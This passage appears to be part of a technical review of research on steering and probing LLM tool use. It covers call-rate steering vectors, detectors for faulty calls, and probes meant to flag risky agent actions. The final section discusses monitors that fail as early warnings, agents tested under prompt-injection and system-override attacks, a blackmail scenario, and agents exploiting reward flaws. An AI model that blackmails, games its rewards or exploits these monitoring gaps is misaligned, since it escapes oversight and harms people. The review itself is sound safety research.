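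Gong and colleagues repeated the procedure on six more models, with a new vector for each. On τ²-Bench, the average of the induction and suppression rates ranged from 48% to 85% across the seven models. With the web, SQL and email tools, Granite 3.3 8B's vector worked on 43% of decisions, while every other model's worked on more than 87%. On requests without an action verb, Granite's worked on 35.5%, while every other model's worked on more than 93%.

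Their explanation of how the vector forms is also relevant to thresholds. In Qwen3 8B, the prompt's instructions for formatting a tool call strongly incline the model to make one. With the full prompt, the average probability of a call was 0.85 for neutral requests and 0.004 for "discuss"-type requests. Without the format instructions, both averages fell almost to zero. With the format instructions but no tool descriptions or model role, both exceeded 0.99.

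Verbs such as "discuss" activate features that suppress this tendency. Removing the contributions of five such features, out of 655,360, raised the call rate on "discuss"-type prompts from 0% to 25.5%. An operator who rewrites the format instructions could therefore change how often the model calls a tool without changing what any request needs. An action probe might detect the change, but there is no reason to expect a need probe to detect it.

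### A shared direction for the call rate

In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) built a direction from several tools at once. They gave each model a search engine, a calculator and Python, and ranked a few thousand questions by the probability that the reply would open with a tool call. The direction is the average hidden state for the top tenth of questions minus the average for the bottom tenth.

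Three Qwen3 models, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS 20B were each steered with their own vector. Without steering, call rates ranged from 7% in Qwen3 4B to 83% in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Subtracting twice the vector lowered the rate to 0% in every model, and adding twice the vector raised it to 82% in Qwen3 4B and 100% in the other four. The method therefore transfers well across architectures.

On Qwen3 4B, the extra calls mostly went to the appropriate tool. At twice the vector's strength, 99% of calls on mathematical word problems used the calculator and 90% of those on coding-type tasks used Python. Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS rarely chose Python at any strength, so the choice of tool still depended on the model.

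The most relevant test for transfer covered six tools that were not used to build the shared direction: translation, weather, unit conversion, email, SQL and stock prices. Subtracting the shared direction lowered the log-probability of a tool call by 20.1–26.8, while subtracting directions built separately for each tool lowered it by 16.6–23.1. The shared direction had the larger effect on every tool except SQL.

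This supports a shared component, but it doesn't show that the shared direction is better. The shared direction came from a few thousand questions, while each tool's own direction came from about 400, so the separate directions may have been noisier. A drop of 20 in log-probability divides the probability by almost 500 million, so both kinds of direction had already suppressed calls almost completely. The comparison also doesn't include a random direction or test whether the shared direction can induce calls to the new tools.

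A further experiment suggests that Qwen3 4B's decision to call a tool depends on other information in the hidden state besides the position along this direction. Chen and colleagues gave every question's hidden state the same position along the direction, then moved that position from low to high. This raised the call rate from 1% to 100% in Gemma 4, but only from 1% to 16% in Qwen3 4B. Qwen's rate reached 82% when they instead added the vector, which left the differences between questions in place.

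Some of that information may be about whether the model needs the tool. When the researchers added the vector to Qwen3 4B, the new searches were mainly for questions about obscure subjects, which the model was less likely to know. Before they completely removed the direction from Gemma 4, the model searched on 95% of questions about obscure subjects and 69% of those about popular ones. Afterwards, it searched on 99% and 97%.

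Chen and colleagues conclude that the information separating known from unknown questions is carried along the call direction. If so, need and action are more closely linked in Gemma 4 than the near-zero cosines in Qwen and Llama would suggest. But when the call rates for known and unknown questions are both close to 100%, the difference between them must be small, whatever the intervention removed. An intervention that kept the overall call rate near 50% would test the claim better.

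### Do different tools have different signals?

The same team had also built a separate vector for each tool in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026). They prompted five Mistral and Llama models to begin every step with a heading such as Reasoning, Code, Search or AskUser. For each tool, they subtracted the average hidden state at the tool's heading from the average at the Reasoning heading. Adding this vector to the hidden state as a new heading begins steers the model away from that tool.

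On mathematics, this cut the average number of calls per problem from 3.90 to 0.56 for Mistral 7B and from 1.55 to 0.13 for Mistral Small. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 10.6 points. On questions that need current information, accuracy fell by 10 to 14 points. Fewer searches can't explain every drop, because Mistral Nemo lost 12 points while making about as many calls as before (1.20 per question instead of 1.19). The vector must have disrupted something else.

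The hidden states at tool headings did not align consistently with these vectors. Many had a negative cosine with the vector, as expected, but the values varied widely and often formed two clusters. The vectors for different tools also overlapped little. Chen and colleagues took the 10% of positions with the largest values in each tool's vector, then divided the number of positions the tools shared by the number that appeared for at least one of them. This ratio was 0.11–0.23 for pairs of tools and 0.04–0.07 for all three. They conclude that each tool has a largely distinct internal signature.

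The overlap is low but well above chance. Two random selections of 10% would have an overlap of about 0.05, and three would have about 0.004. So the pairs overlap two to four times as much as expected by chance, and the three together more than ten times as much.

The cosines between tool vectors, which range from 0.32 to 0.64, are harder to interpret because each vector is a difference from the same kind of Reasoning state. If the states for Reasoning, Code and Search were unrelated and equally large, the Code and Search vectors would already have a cosine of 0.5. The reported values therefore don't show whether Code and Search share anything except that neither is Reasoning. Each tool also came mainly from its own type of task, with code for mathematics, search for current facts and AskUser for vague requests, so some of the differences may reflect the task rather than the tool.

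In *ASA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar mixture of shared and domain-specific structure and designed a controller around it. They computed a separate direction for code, mathematics, search and translation by subtracting the average state for requests that don't need a tool from the average for those that do. The overlap between domains ranged from 0.03 for search and translation to 0.42 for code and translation, where 1 is a direction's overlap with itself.

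At run time, a linear classifier called a router assigns the request to a domain, and that domain's own probe estimates the probability that a tool is needed. If the probability is high, the controller adds the domain's direction and a direction computed from all domains. If it is low, the controller subtracts both, and if it is in between, the controller does nothing. On MTU-Bench, a tool-use benchmark, this method raised the F1 score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 0.18 to 0.50 and cut false calls from 15% to 5%.

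The need probes in this work had AUROCs of about 0.999 on three Qwen2.5 models, yet the models failed to call a tool in more than 80% of the cases where the probe indicated need. This looks like a more extreme version of the gap Cheng and colleagues found. But the labels depend only on the request, and Cheng and colleagues argue that earlier datasets mostly contain obvious cases, such as fetching the weather or paraphrasing a paragraph. Shuffled labels gave an AUROC of about 0.50, which is evidence against leakage but doesn't rule out that the probes detect an easy difference in wording. Transferring the router to a new domain also requires new labelled examples, a new direction and a new probe.

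### Which tool the model will choose

After deciding to call a tool, a model must still choose which one. Wu and colleagues studied this choice in 12 instruction-tuned models. They represented each tool by an average hidden state, called a tool vector. In the eight models with at least 4 billion parameters, adding the difference between two tool vectors switched the call to the target tool for 56–78% of pairs. Random vectors changed the call in at most 3 of 210 cases.

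Wu and colleagues reported much higher success rates in an earlier version of the paper: 77–100% overall, and 93–100% for models with at least 4 billion parameters. For the revision, they recounted the saved outputs and required the full name of the tool, not just its beginning. This matters because steering at the last layer affects only the first token of the name. It could turn a weather request into a search, but could not turn get_weather into get_news, since both start with "get".

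At the last layer, directly writing the target's first token worked at least as well as steering. But in the middle layers of three models, the steering direction changed more calls than a direction that only raised the score of the target's name. The vectors therefore contain some information about the choice before the model turns it into a word.

It is harder to tell whether a probe reads the model's choice of tool or only the request, because a text encoder that saw only the request predicted the right tool about as well as the hidden states did. Wu and colleagues therefore shuffled the tool list, which sometimes changes the model's answer while the request stays the same. When the answer changed, only Gemma 3 4B's hidden state clearly followed the model's choice, matching the answer for the current order 172 times and the answer for the other order 75 times. The corresponding counts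 were 76 and 76 for Qwen3 4B, and 92 and 80 for Llama 3.1 8B.

The results were weaker in multi-turn settings. In stored τ-bench conversations, steering switched 31–43% of calls to the intended tool, while random vectors switched almost none. In a live test on 20 airline tasks, the researchers replaced the model's chosen tool with the one its hidden state indicated. Changes in task success ranged from −30 to +5 percentage points across five models, and none was statistically significant. An attempt to use a tool vector from one model family in another also failed.

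### A bias towards calling

An action probe's threshold depends on how strongly the model favours tool calls by default. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, used sparse autoencoders to measure this tendency in six models on When2Call. They selected one set of features that were more active when the model called a tool, and another set that were more active when it asked the user for missing information. Five or fewer features typically predicted the decision almost as well as the full hidden state.

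They then subtracted the average activity of the no-call features from that of the call features to give a margin m, and fitted the formula

P(call) = σ(βm + β₀)

where β is the effect of the margin and β₀ is a constant bias. For Qwen3.5 4B, β was about 4.0 and β₀ about 2.1. When the two sets of features were equally active (m = 0), the estimated probability of a call was 0.89. It fell to 0.5 only at m = −0.53, where the no-call features were clearly more active. All six models had a bias in the same direction.

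Equal activity isn't necessarily a neutral point, however, because the two sets contain different features and one unit of activity may not mean the same in both. A different choice of features could move the zero of m and change β₀. Shi and colleagues varied the SAE's layer, its random seed and how many features it keeps active at once, and found the same sign of bias in 34 of 36 settings. The bias is therefore fairly robust, though its size has no clear meaning across models.

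Shifting the hidden states to cancel the bias raised Qwen3.5 9B's accuracy on no-call cases from 37.6% to 54.6%, while its accuracy on call cases fell from 96.5% to 91.7%. Gemma 3 4B barely changed, and Gemma 3 1B became less accurate overall. The features hardly separated correct calls from unnecessary ones in the two Gemma models. In the other models, unnecessary calls had lower margins than correct ones, so the action signal also contained some information about whether a call was appropriate.

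### One direction or several?

The evidence fits a mixture better than either extreme. Suppose the direction for each tool is the sum of a shared part c and a part s that belongs only to that tool. If the specific parts are unrelated and equally large, the cosine between two tools' directions is

|c|²/(|c|² + |s|²)

If the domain overlaps reported by Wang and colleagues are cosines, the search and translation vectors would share only 3% of their squared length, but the code and translation vectors would share 42%. Even a small shared part could be enough for steering, because a researcher can scale up the vector until the call rate changes.

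The best evidence for a shared part comes from Gong and colleagues, because their vector had an effect in long conversations with unfamiliar tools and random vectors did not. Chen and colleagues' call-rate results add evidence from six new tools, but the requests were simple templates and there was no random control. The low overlaps point the other way, but they come from studies in which tools and subjects mostly changed together, so they may exaggerate how specific the signal is to each tool.

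Results also vary with prompt format. In Llama 3.1 8B, Chen and colleagues' Code vector, built from text headings, still removed 63.9% of calls when the model wrote its actions in JSON. A vector built from JSON examples removed only 15.5% of calls when the model used headings. Training an action probe on several tools and formats should help it transfer, because a probe trained on just one can rely on features that the others lack.

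### Why steering doesn't predict transfer

A direction must meet different requirements for steering than for probing. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, (a, t). The model calls a tool whenever a is above zero, while t depends only on the topic. In the training data, every tool call comes from a mathematics request with hidden state (1, 1), and every direct answer comes from a trivia question with hidden state (−1, −1). Subtracting the average state for direct answers from the average for tool calls gives (2, 2).

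In a new dataset, the calls come from trivia at (1, −3) and the direct answers from mathematics at (−1, 3). Adding (2, 2) to a direct answer gives (1, 5), so the model calls a tool and steering succeeds. But a probe with weights (2, 2) gives every call a total of −4 and every direct answer +4, so it ranks every pair the wrong way round and its AUROC is 0. Steering works as long as it moves a in the right direction, but the probe's total also depends on everything else that varies along its weights.

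If a third number always equals *a*, a probe could read it accurately on any dataset, even if changing it had no effect on later layers.

Chen and colleagues found a partial example of this in Llama 3.1 70B. They compared directions of equal length, measuring how well each separated Code headings from Reasoning headings and how much each reduced the number of tool calls on 200 mathematics problems.

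| Direction | AUROC | Average calls after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.000 | 1.235 |
| Difference between averages | 0.945 | 0.235 |
| Random | 0.614 | 1.680 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.631 | 1.755 |

The probe separated the headings perfectly but was much less effective for steering than the difference between averages. Similarly, Esakkiraja and colleagues predicted GLM-Z1 9B's action on When2Call with an AUROC above 0.90, but subtracting their steering vector removed only 11% of its calls at the strongest setting they tried.

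Researchers have to freeze an action probe and test its predictions on new data to find out whether it transfers. Shi and colleagues came close to this test when they applied their fixed When2Call features to 100 examples from ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark. In four models, the estimated bias towards calling had the same sign as on When2Call, and steering with the frozen features raised these models' average accuracy from 78.0% to 83.75%. However, the main results don't include an AUROC for predicting calls on ACEBench. The bias couldn't be estimated for the two Gemma models because one called a tool on every example with a classifiable decision and the other called one on 98 of 100.

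## Do probes for faulty tool calls hold across error types and models?

A model can be right to call a tool and still write a faulty call. Most probes for faulty calls read the model's hidden state while it writes the call or just after. They beat guessing on nearly every model tested and partly work on error types absent from their training data. On new datasets, they often lose at least half of their margin over guessing. The evidence that probes work better on larger models is weaker than it first looks.

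### Eighteen models on BFCL

In the broadest test, Yeats and colleagues ran 18 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on the same 750 BFCL requests. Of these, 400 offer a single Python function, 200 offer several Python functions, 100 use Java and 50 use JavaScript. They trained a linear probe for every fifth layer on the last token of each call, using 70% of the requests, and tested it on the rest.

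The probe analysis excludes four models because about a fifth or more of their tool calls were wrong. These include the only two models with fewer than 7 billion parameters. The size comparison therefore covers 14 models: nine with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the "8B" group), one with 14 billion and four with 70 billion.

Most of the 14 had AUROCs above 0.80 at most layers, and the 70B models averaged about 0.06 higher than the 8B ones. Perplexity, the baseline that needs no training, averaged 0.62 for the 8B models and 0.80 for the 70B models. The probes did better in both groups, but perplexity improved three times as much with size, so probing hidden states gives a smaller gain over perplexity on the larger models.

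Catching most of the errors would produce many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 90% of wrong calls, the probes in later layers also flagged about 34% of correct calls from the 70B models and 50–60% of those from the 8B models. At the models' average error rates, only about a quarter of the flagged calls would actually be wrong, for both model sizes.

Each test set has 225 requests and only 20 to 37 wrong calls. A 95% interval around a single probe's AUROC would therefore be roughly ±0.08 to ±0.11, wider than the average gap between the two size groups.

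### Wrong calls or harder languages?

All 14 models in the probe analysis did much worse on Java and JavaScript than on Python. For example, Llama 3.3 70B got 96% of the single-function Python requests right but only 58% of the Java ones. A classifier that used only the programming language would have an AUROC of 0.78 for this model and 0.68–0.79 across all 14, by a calculation that isn't in the paper.

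The probes generally score higher than the language-only score, so they probably detect more than the programming language. But Yeats and colleagues don't report AUROCs for Python alone, which would show how much more. The language-only score is also about 0.03 higher for the 70B models than for the 8B ones, because the larger models' errors are more concentrated in Java and JavaScript. This could explain part of the 0.06 advantage.

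A similar problem affects any test that compares different requests. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) used data in which the same agent attempts the same task many times. A score based only on how often each task fails had an AUROC of up to 0.945 over all runs, but 0.5 for telling apart successful and failed runs of the same task. Monitors that read the early part of a run mostly scored 0.50–0.55 on the same-task comparison.

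Predicting the outcome of a long run is harder than judging a finished call, so those low scores may not apply to tool-call probes. But Yeats and colleagues' BFCL data has only one call per request, so their AUROCs always compare calls from different requests. Sampling several calls for each request and comparing the right ones with the wrong ones would test whether the probes detect faulty calls or just difficult requests.

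### Training on some errors and testing on others

Operators can't list every possible mistake in advance, so Yeats and colleagues also tested probes on kinds of error left out of training. Split A contains wrong values, missing parameters and text that software can't parse. Split B contains unnecessary calls, invented tool or parameter names, and wrong data types. They used half of the correct calls for training and half for testing.

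For many models, probes had AUROCs above 0.75 whether they were trained on error group A and tested on group B or the reverse. Probes on the 70B models scored about 0.05–0.10 higher than those on the 8B models. Results were similar with a second partition, which grouped wrong data types with missing parameters and unparseable text. On the held-out errors, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.61–0.63 for the 8B models and about 0.80 for the 70B models, so a probe that scored just above 0.75 on a 70B model would do worse than perplexity.

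Yeats and colleagues conclude that the probes learn general features of correctness. Their results suggest that different errors share a signal, but mainly for wrong values and wrong data types. Split A consists mostly of wrong values. In the 70B models, split B has only 25 to 32 errors per model, and 71–94% of them are wrong data types. Invented names account for one to three calls per model, too few to show whether a probe detects them.

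Programming language also remains a possible confound. Java and JavaScript make up a fifth of the requests but at least half of each 70B model's errors. If errors in both splits cluster in those languages, a probe that detects the language would also transfer between the splits.

*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) separates three kinds of failure and reads each at its own position, using the activity of individual neurons instead of one probe for all three.

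### New datasets

For a second dataset, Yeats and colleagues took 35,781 single-call Python requests from Glaive, a public collection of function-calling conversations. They trained and tested new probes on these requests for five 8B models, with AUROCs of 0.92–0.98. Since all the requests use Python, a probe can score well without relying on the programming language. However, Glaive reuses request templates, and they don't report keeping each template in either the training set or the test set.

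They then trained probes on one dataset and tested them on the other, in both directions, using only correct calls and calls with wrong values. AUROC peaked at about 0.70–0.75, roughly halfway through the layers. Probes trained on BFCL and tested on Glaive beat chance by about 40–60% as much as probes trained on Glaive. BFCL has only 41 to 54 wrong-value errors per model, so a shortage of training examples could explain some of this loss. A shortage can't easily explain the similar scores for probes trained on Glaive and tested on BFCL, because Glaive has at least 1,000 such errors per model.

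Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, studied one kind of wrong value, an argument the user never supplied. If a user asks for a flight to Sydney without giving a date and the model fills one in, the call counts as faulty even if the date happens to be what the user wanted. They trained detectors on 5,000 scenarios and tested them on 500 tasks with new tools, then on 200 scenarios from ToolAlpaca, a separate dataset based on real-world tools.

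| Detector | Qwen3 4B, new tools | Qwen3 4B, ToolAlpaca | Llama-xLAM-2 8B, new tools | Llama-xLAM-2 8B, ToolAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.782 | 0.616 | 0.833 | 0.514 |
| Separate model that reads the text | 0.915 | 0.884 | 0.903 | 0.630 |
| Adapter | 0.966 | 0.925 | 0.926 | 0.649 |

The linear probe kept 41% of its margin over guessing on Qwen and only 4% on Llama. New tools alone can't explain the drop, because the first test also used tools that weren't in the training data.

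The adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes the hidden states while the original model stays fixed. A linear probe on Qwen's changed states fell only from 0.944 to 0.915. The original states must therefore contain information that transfers, even though the ordinary linear probe mostly missed it. On Llama, all three detectors, including the one that reads only text, lost most of their margin, so ToolAlpaca may be a harder test for its calls.

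An earlier method also lost its advantage on unfamiliar tools. In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) decoded a draft of the call from each layer of three Llama models and measured how closely each draft matched the final call. A classifier combined these similarities with the model's token probabilities. When they held out each of 50 tools in turn, the classifier did no better than token probabilities recalibrated on labelled calls from all 50 tools.

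Bhandari and Lingthep varied the test conditions rather than the tools. They trained probes on ordinary runs of AgentDojo, a benchmark with office, banking, travel and Slack tasks, and tested them on held-out tasks with and without attacks. They compared the probes with a baseline, token entropy, which is the average uncertainty in the model's next-token probabilities over the tool call.

| Condition | GLM 9B: probe / entropy | Qwen2.5 7B: probe / entropy | Qwen2.5 14B: probe / entropy |
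|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.699 / 0.718 | 0.621 / 0.799 | 0.695 / 0.736 |
| Prompt injection | 0.676 / 0.723 | 0.642 / 0.819 | 0.702 / 0.763 |
| Tool poisoning | 0.711 / 0.733 | 0.642 / 0.799 | 0.731 / 0.759 |
| System override | 0.621 / 0.711 | 0.575 / 0.782 | 0.431 / 0.758 |

Two of the three attacks hardly affected the probes. Under system override, all three probes got worse, and the 14B model's probe ranked correct calls as riskier than faulty ones more often than not. System override was also the only condition in which entropy's lead stayed significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Entropy had an advantage because it uses the finished call, while these probes read the model's state before it starts writing the call.

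### A cheap probe against repeated sampling

Healy and colleagues compared probes with a method that takes more compute, which is to run the model several times and flag a call if the runs disagree. They used Glaive requests about calculations, personal finance, health, sustainability and shopping, and trained a separate small neural network as the probe for each of three models. The table shows results for one of their two versions of repeated sampling; results for the other were almost identical.

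| Model | Accuracy of always answering "correct" | Probe accuracy | Faulty calls found by probe | Faulty calls found by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76% | 86% | 53% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 73% | 61% | 73% |
| Qwen 7B | 83% | 74% | 62% | 45% |

The probe finds more faulty calls than sampling only on Qwen. The paper presents it as finding more on every model, but its comparison uses the probe's average over correct and faulty calls, which is 86% for GPT-OSS. Sampling made almost no false alarms, while only 34% of the Qwen probe's warnings were right. The probe's main advantage is that it needs a single run.

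Its raw accuracy also exaggerates the differences between the models. Balanced accuracy is 75% for GPT-OSS, 71% for Llama and 69% for Qwen. Much of the gap in raw accuracy therefore comes from how often each model makes mistakes. Even these figures may be too high. The stated 20% test split would contain about 482 calls, but the results for GPT-OSS and Llama cover all 2,411, so they may include training examples.

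### Do larger models have better probes?

The results of a second comparison across models differ from those of the BFCL study. In *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?*, Noël, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 750 to 1,000 Glaive requests each. They kept requests with the same reference call on the same side of the train-test split. Their hidden-state probe is a small neural network that uses the same token positions as Healy and colleagues' probe, but at eight layers instead of one.

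They compared it with two detectors that use attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Both detectors treat these weights as a network and measure properties such as how well connected it is. One keeps each layer's measurements separate, while the other summarises how they change from layer to layer.

| Model | Hidden-state probe | Attention, separate layers | Attention, summary |
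|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.922 | 0.918 | 0.856 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 0.967 | 0.918 | 0.894 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.947 | 0.957 | 0.896 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.948 | 0.933 | 0.905 |
| Phi-4 Mini 3.8B | 0.969 | 0.924 | 0.432 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.848 | 0.870 | 0.888 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.882 | 0.917 | 0.907 |

Here the hidden-state probe does worst on the two largest models. Noël and colleagues recommend the separate-layer detector for models up to 3B and from 14B up, and the summary detector at 8B. The data don't support such a precise rule. At 8B, the 95% intervals are 0.778 to 0.911 for the hidden-state probe and 0.831 to 0.935 for the summary detector, and the leading detectors' intervals overlap at the other sizes too.

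To isolate the effect of size, Noël and colleagues repeated the test on only the three Llama models, with about 437 requests each. The hidden-state probe's scores were nearly flat, at 0.886, 0.919 and 0.916 from the smallest model to the largest. Llama 3.1 8B had scored 0.848 in the earlier run, and the gap between its two scores is larger than the 0.06 size effect on BFCL. The researchers attribute the gap to the smaller sample.

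In this test, the score of the detector with separate attention layers rose from 0.570 on the 1B model to 0.839 on the 8B model. The paper concludes that size alone caused the improvement, but the 8B model also came from a different Llama release and ran at reduced numerical precision. The same detector had scored 0.918 on the 1B model in the main test, where it could use every layer and about twice as many requests. That difference between tests is larger than the gain from 1B to 8B.

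Their explanation for the failure on Phi-4 Mini has a similar problem. They attribute the failure to grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share some of their computations. But the summary detector worked well on all three Llama models in the main test, and they say those models also use grouped-query attention.

The researchers also tested 500 harder BFCL requests, which involve several calls or a choice between functions. The hidden-state probe scored 0.898 on Llama 3B, 0.800 on Qwen 3B and 0.679 on Llama 8B. The researchers describe this as transfer from single-call training, but the intervals are about as wide as a small held-out part of the 500 would give, so it isn't clear whether they reused the Glaive probes unchanged or trained new ones.

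Noël (2026) had argued earlier, in *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild*, that larger models' errors are easier to detect. The main evidence was a single attention measure that caught 213 of 217 faulty calls from Llama 3.1 8B. Only 23.6% of its warnings were correct, so it flagged about 900 of the 1,000 calls. If it had flagged every call, 21.7% of its warnings would have been correct. Its AUROC was only 0.541.

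### Layers, training and accuracy

The choice of layer has the most consistent effect in the BFCL study. Yeats and colleagues found the best average results in middle to late layers, both on familiar errors and in transfer between datasets, so the last layer, which Healy and colleagues used, may not be ideal. The best layer varies a lot between models, though. In slides for *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2026) listed the best layer on BFCL for each of 15 models. The best layer was 5 for xLAM-2 8B and 30 for Hermes 2 Pro 8B, although both are Llama models with 32 layers.

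The slides also include three pairs of related models at 8B and 70B. AUROC rose with size from 0.867 to 0.916 for Llama and from 0.769 to 0.823 for xLAM, but fell from 0.910 to 0.840 for CoALM.

The effect of post-training, the stage that adapts a model to follow instructions or use tools, is even less certain. In the paper, probes on the five 8B models tuned for general instructions scored about 0.05 higher than probes on the four tuned for tools. In the slides, however, the same four tool-tuned models had higher best-layer scores, averaging 0.84 compared with 0.81 for four general models.

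Yeats and colleagues tried to control for other differences by comparing two models built on the same base. Probes scored 0.90–0.95 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 0.72–0.83 on Hermes 3, which has extra training for tool use. But Llama got 47% of its calls wrong and Hermes only 16%, so Llama's probe had almost three times as many errors to learn from. Wrong data types made up nearly four-fifths of Llama's errors but less than a third of Hermes's. The higher scores on Llama may therefore reflect an easier task rather than a better signal.

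A model's accuracy at calling tools seems to be a poor predictor of how well its probe works. Among the nine 8B models, accuracy explained 0.5% of the variation in probe AUROC (R² = 0.005). But those models' accuracies range only from 83.6% to 88.8%. With nine points, the data are also compatible with a true R² of almost 0.5, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

### Why these comparisons can't isolate a cause

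In the BFCL study, probes tend to perform better on larger models, at middle-to-late layers and, less clearly, on models with general instruction tuning. Only the layer comparison uses the same model and the same tool calls throughout. Different models also differ in their training data, error rate, types of error and which requests are hard for them, and any of these can raise or lower a probe's AUROC.

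The size comparison also has fewer independent cases than it seems. All four 70B models are Llama models or fine-tuned versions of them, so whatever makes Llama easy or hard to probe affects the whole group. The 8B group also includes Falcon, Granite, Ministral and Qwen models. With one model at 14B and none between 14B and 70B, no statistical adjustment could separate the effects of size and family.

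Yeats and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are correlational. Each model in these comparisons has its own probe, so even a firm link between model size and probe quality would be evidence only about recipe transfer. Healy and colleagues leave developing a single detector that works across several model families to future work.

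## Do probes for risky or harmful actions transfer?

A tool call can match its reference and still do damage, so an operator may also want to know how dangerous the next call is. Probes that detect risky subject matter in a conversation transfer well, with AUROCs of about 0.9 on unfamiliar datasets. Probes for unsafe agent behavior lose more than half of their advantage over chance on new benchmarks. Probes meant to predict a harmful action before the model takes it may mostly have detected the kind of situation the model was in.

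### Why risk is harder to label than need

Whether the sum from When2Tool needs a calculator depends on the request and, by some definitions, on the model's arithmetic. The harm a call does also depends on who authorised it, what the tool does and where the instruction came from. In an example from *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile an invoice. The agent pays the right vendor the right amount, but the user had authorised only a review. The same call would be fine in a conversation where the user had authorised the payment.

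Datasets also define risk differently. *ToolSafe* (2026) compares four agent-safety datasets and separates calls to harmful tools from calls that pass risky arguments to a harmless tool. It also treats instructions injected by a third party as a distinct source of harm. Some datasets label each step, while others label only the finished run. Tatsat and Shater assign tiers by the tool's name alone.

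### Reading the situation or the coming action

Fomin, David and LeVi (2026), in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, ask whether a probe detects what a model is about to do or only what is in the prompt and the conversation so far. A probe can score well by doing only the second. Suppose agents misbehave in 80% of runs on banking tasks, 50% on coding tasks and 20% on email tasks, with equally many runs of each. A probe that detected only the type of task would predict misbehavior with an AUROC of 0.77. It would do no better than chance within any one type, and it could not predict misbehavior on a fourth type.

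They tested three methods, each on a different model, and all three failed as early warnings.

In Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, the first method used a direction that perfectly separates a fine-tuned version of the model from the original (AUROC 1.000). But the score along this direction never crossed the threshold in the 143 contexts that the researchers audited just before the assistant's turn. It also stayed below the threshold in all 342 cases where the researchers supplied unsafe text and Qwen continued with more unsafe text. A monitor using this threshold would have missed all 342 cases, though the direction might still rank contexts usefully, since these counts test only one threshold.

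For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes read the last token of the unsafe text that the researchers had supplied. They identified the prompt's domain with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's future behavior reached an AUROC of 0.801, but its accuracy was only 5.1 points higher than always giving the majority answer. Probes trained on one domain and tested on another brought no gain in five of six domain pairs, counting each direction separately. Because the domain is so easy to identify, some of the 0.801 may come from differences between domains, as in the invented example. A probe trained on a single domain can't exploit those differences, so the failed transfers also suggest that any signal within a domain was specific to it.

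*Gemma 3 27B.* The last method measured how far hidden states lay along directions for emotions, in a scenario where the model could use a tool for blackmail. The readings made sense as descriptions of the scenario. The researchers then compared two versions with the same opening text, and the hidden states were indistinguishable until the first difference in the input. A model computes its hidden states from the text so far, so no monitor of hidden states or words could have told the versions apart before then. The result therefore reflects a limit on any early warning more than a defect of the emotion directions. Steering also gave little support for the emotion directions, because their effects looked less specific when the researchers compared them with those of directions for cats, weather, sports and geography.

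Fomin and colleagues conclude that a monitor has to generalise across scenarios and actions and also pass controls with unrelated concepts. A test of generalisation would vary the scenario and the action separately. In such a test, a probe for the upcoming action should distinguish similar scenarios that lead to different actions, and give similar outputs for different scenarios that lead to the same kind of action.

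Other studies show the same confusion. In *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack*, a probe on a computer-use agent had an AUROC of 0.998, but its labels recorded only whether an injected instruction was on the screen, so the score couldn't show that the agent had recognised an attack. In *probing for calibrated rare action*, a classifier that counted the words in the prompt reached 0.90, while the probe reached 0.83 on email-related tasks. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* studied agents that exploit flaws in how a task is scored. A high reading on its internal measure indicated a general tendency to exploit these flaws, but not necessarily an exploit at the next step. Adding the model's output uncertainty and features of the decision improved the predictions.

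### High-stakes conversations

The best evidence for transfer comes from probes that classify the content of a conversation rather than predict what the model will do. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) defines an interaction as high-stakes if its text indicates that the model's outputs or actions could have serious consequences. A request for medical advice can therefore qualify even if the model answers it well.

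The probes were trained on about 8,000 short texts written by GPT-4o and tested on six existing datasets, including medical records, mental-health posts and ToolACE, a set of tool-use conversations. The average AUROC was 0.916 for Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained the same way on Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.913 and 0.887. A TF-IDF classifier did much worse on the same datasets, so the probes were detecting more than vocabulary.

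The test favoured the probes in some ways. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the definition of high stakes stayed the same, and the researchers dropped texts with ambiguous or low-confidence labels. They used parts of four of the datasets while developing the probes and kept two others back entirely. The probes beat every text-based baseline except the largest model on one of these two, but lost to almost every baseline on the other, which consists of mental-health posts.

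At a threshold that flags 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. If one conversation in a hundred were high-stakes, about 30% of the conversations the probe flagged would be high-stakes. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter that uses little compute and passes uncertain cases to a model that uses more. As few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved the probes considerably.

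Thresholds may need such examples too. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, its probes for harmful requests flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

The high-stakes probes that used every token of the conversation did best, while those that used only the last token, as many tool-use probes do, consistently did poorly. This suggests that evidence about the stakes is spread over the whole conversation.

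### From short inputs to long ones

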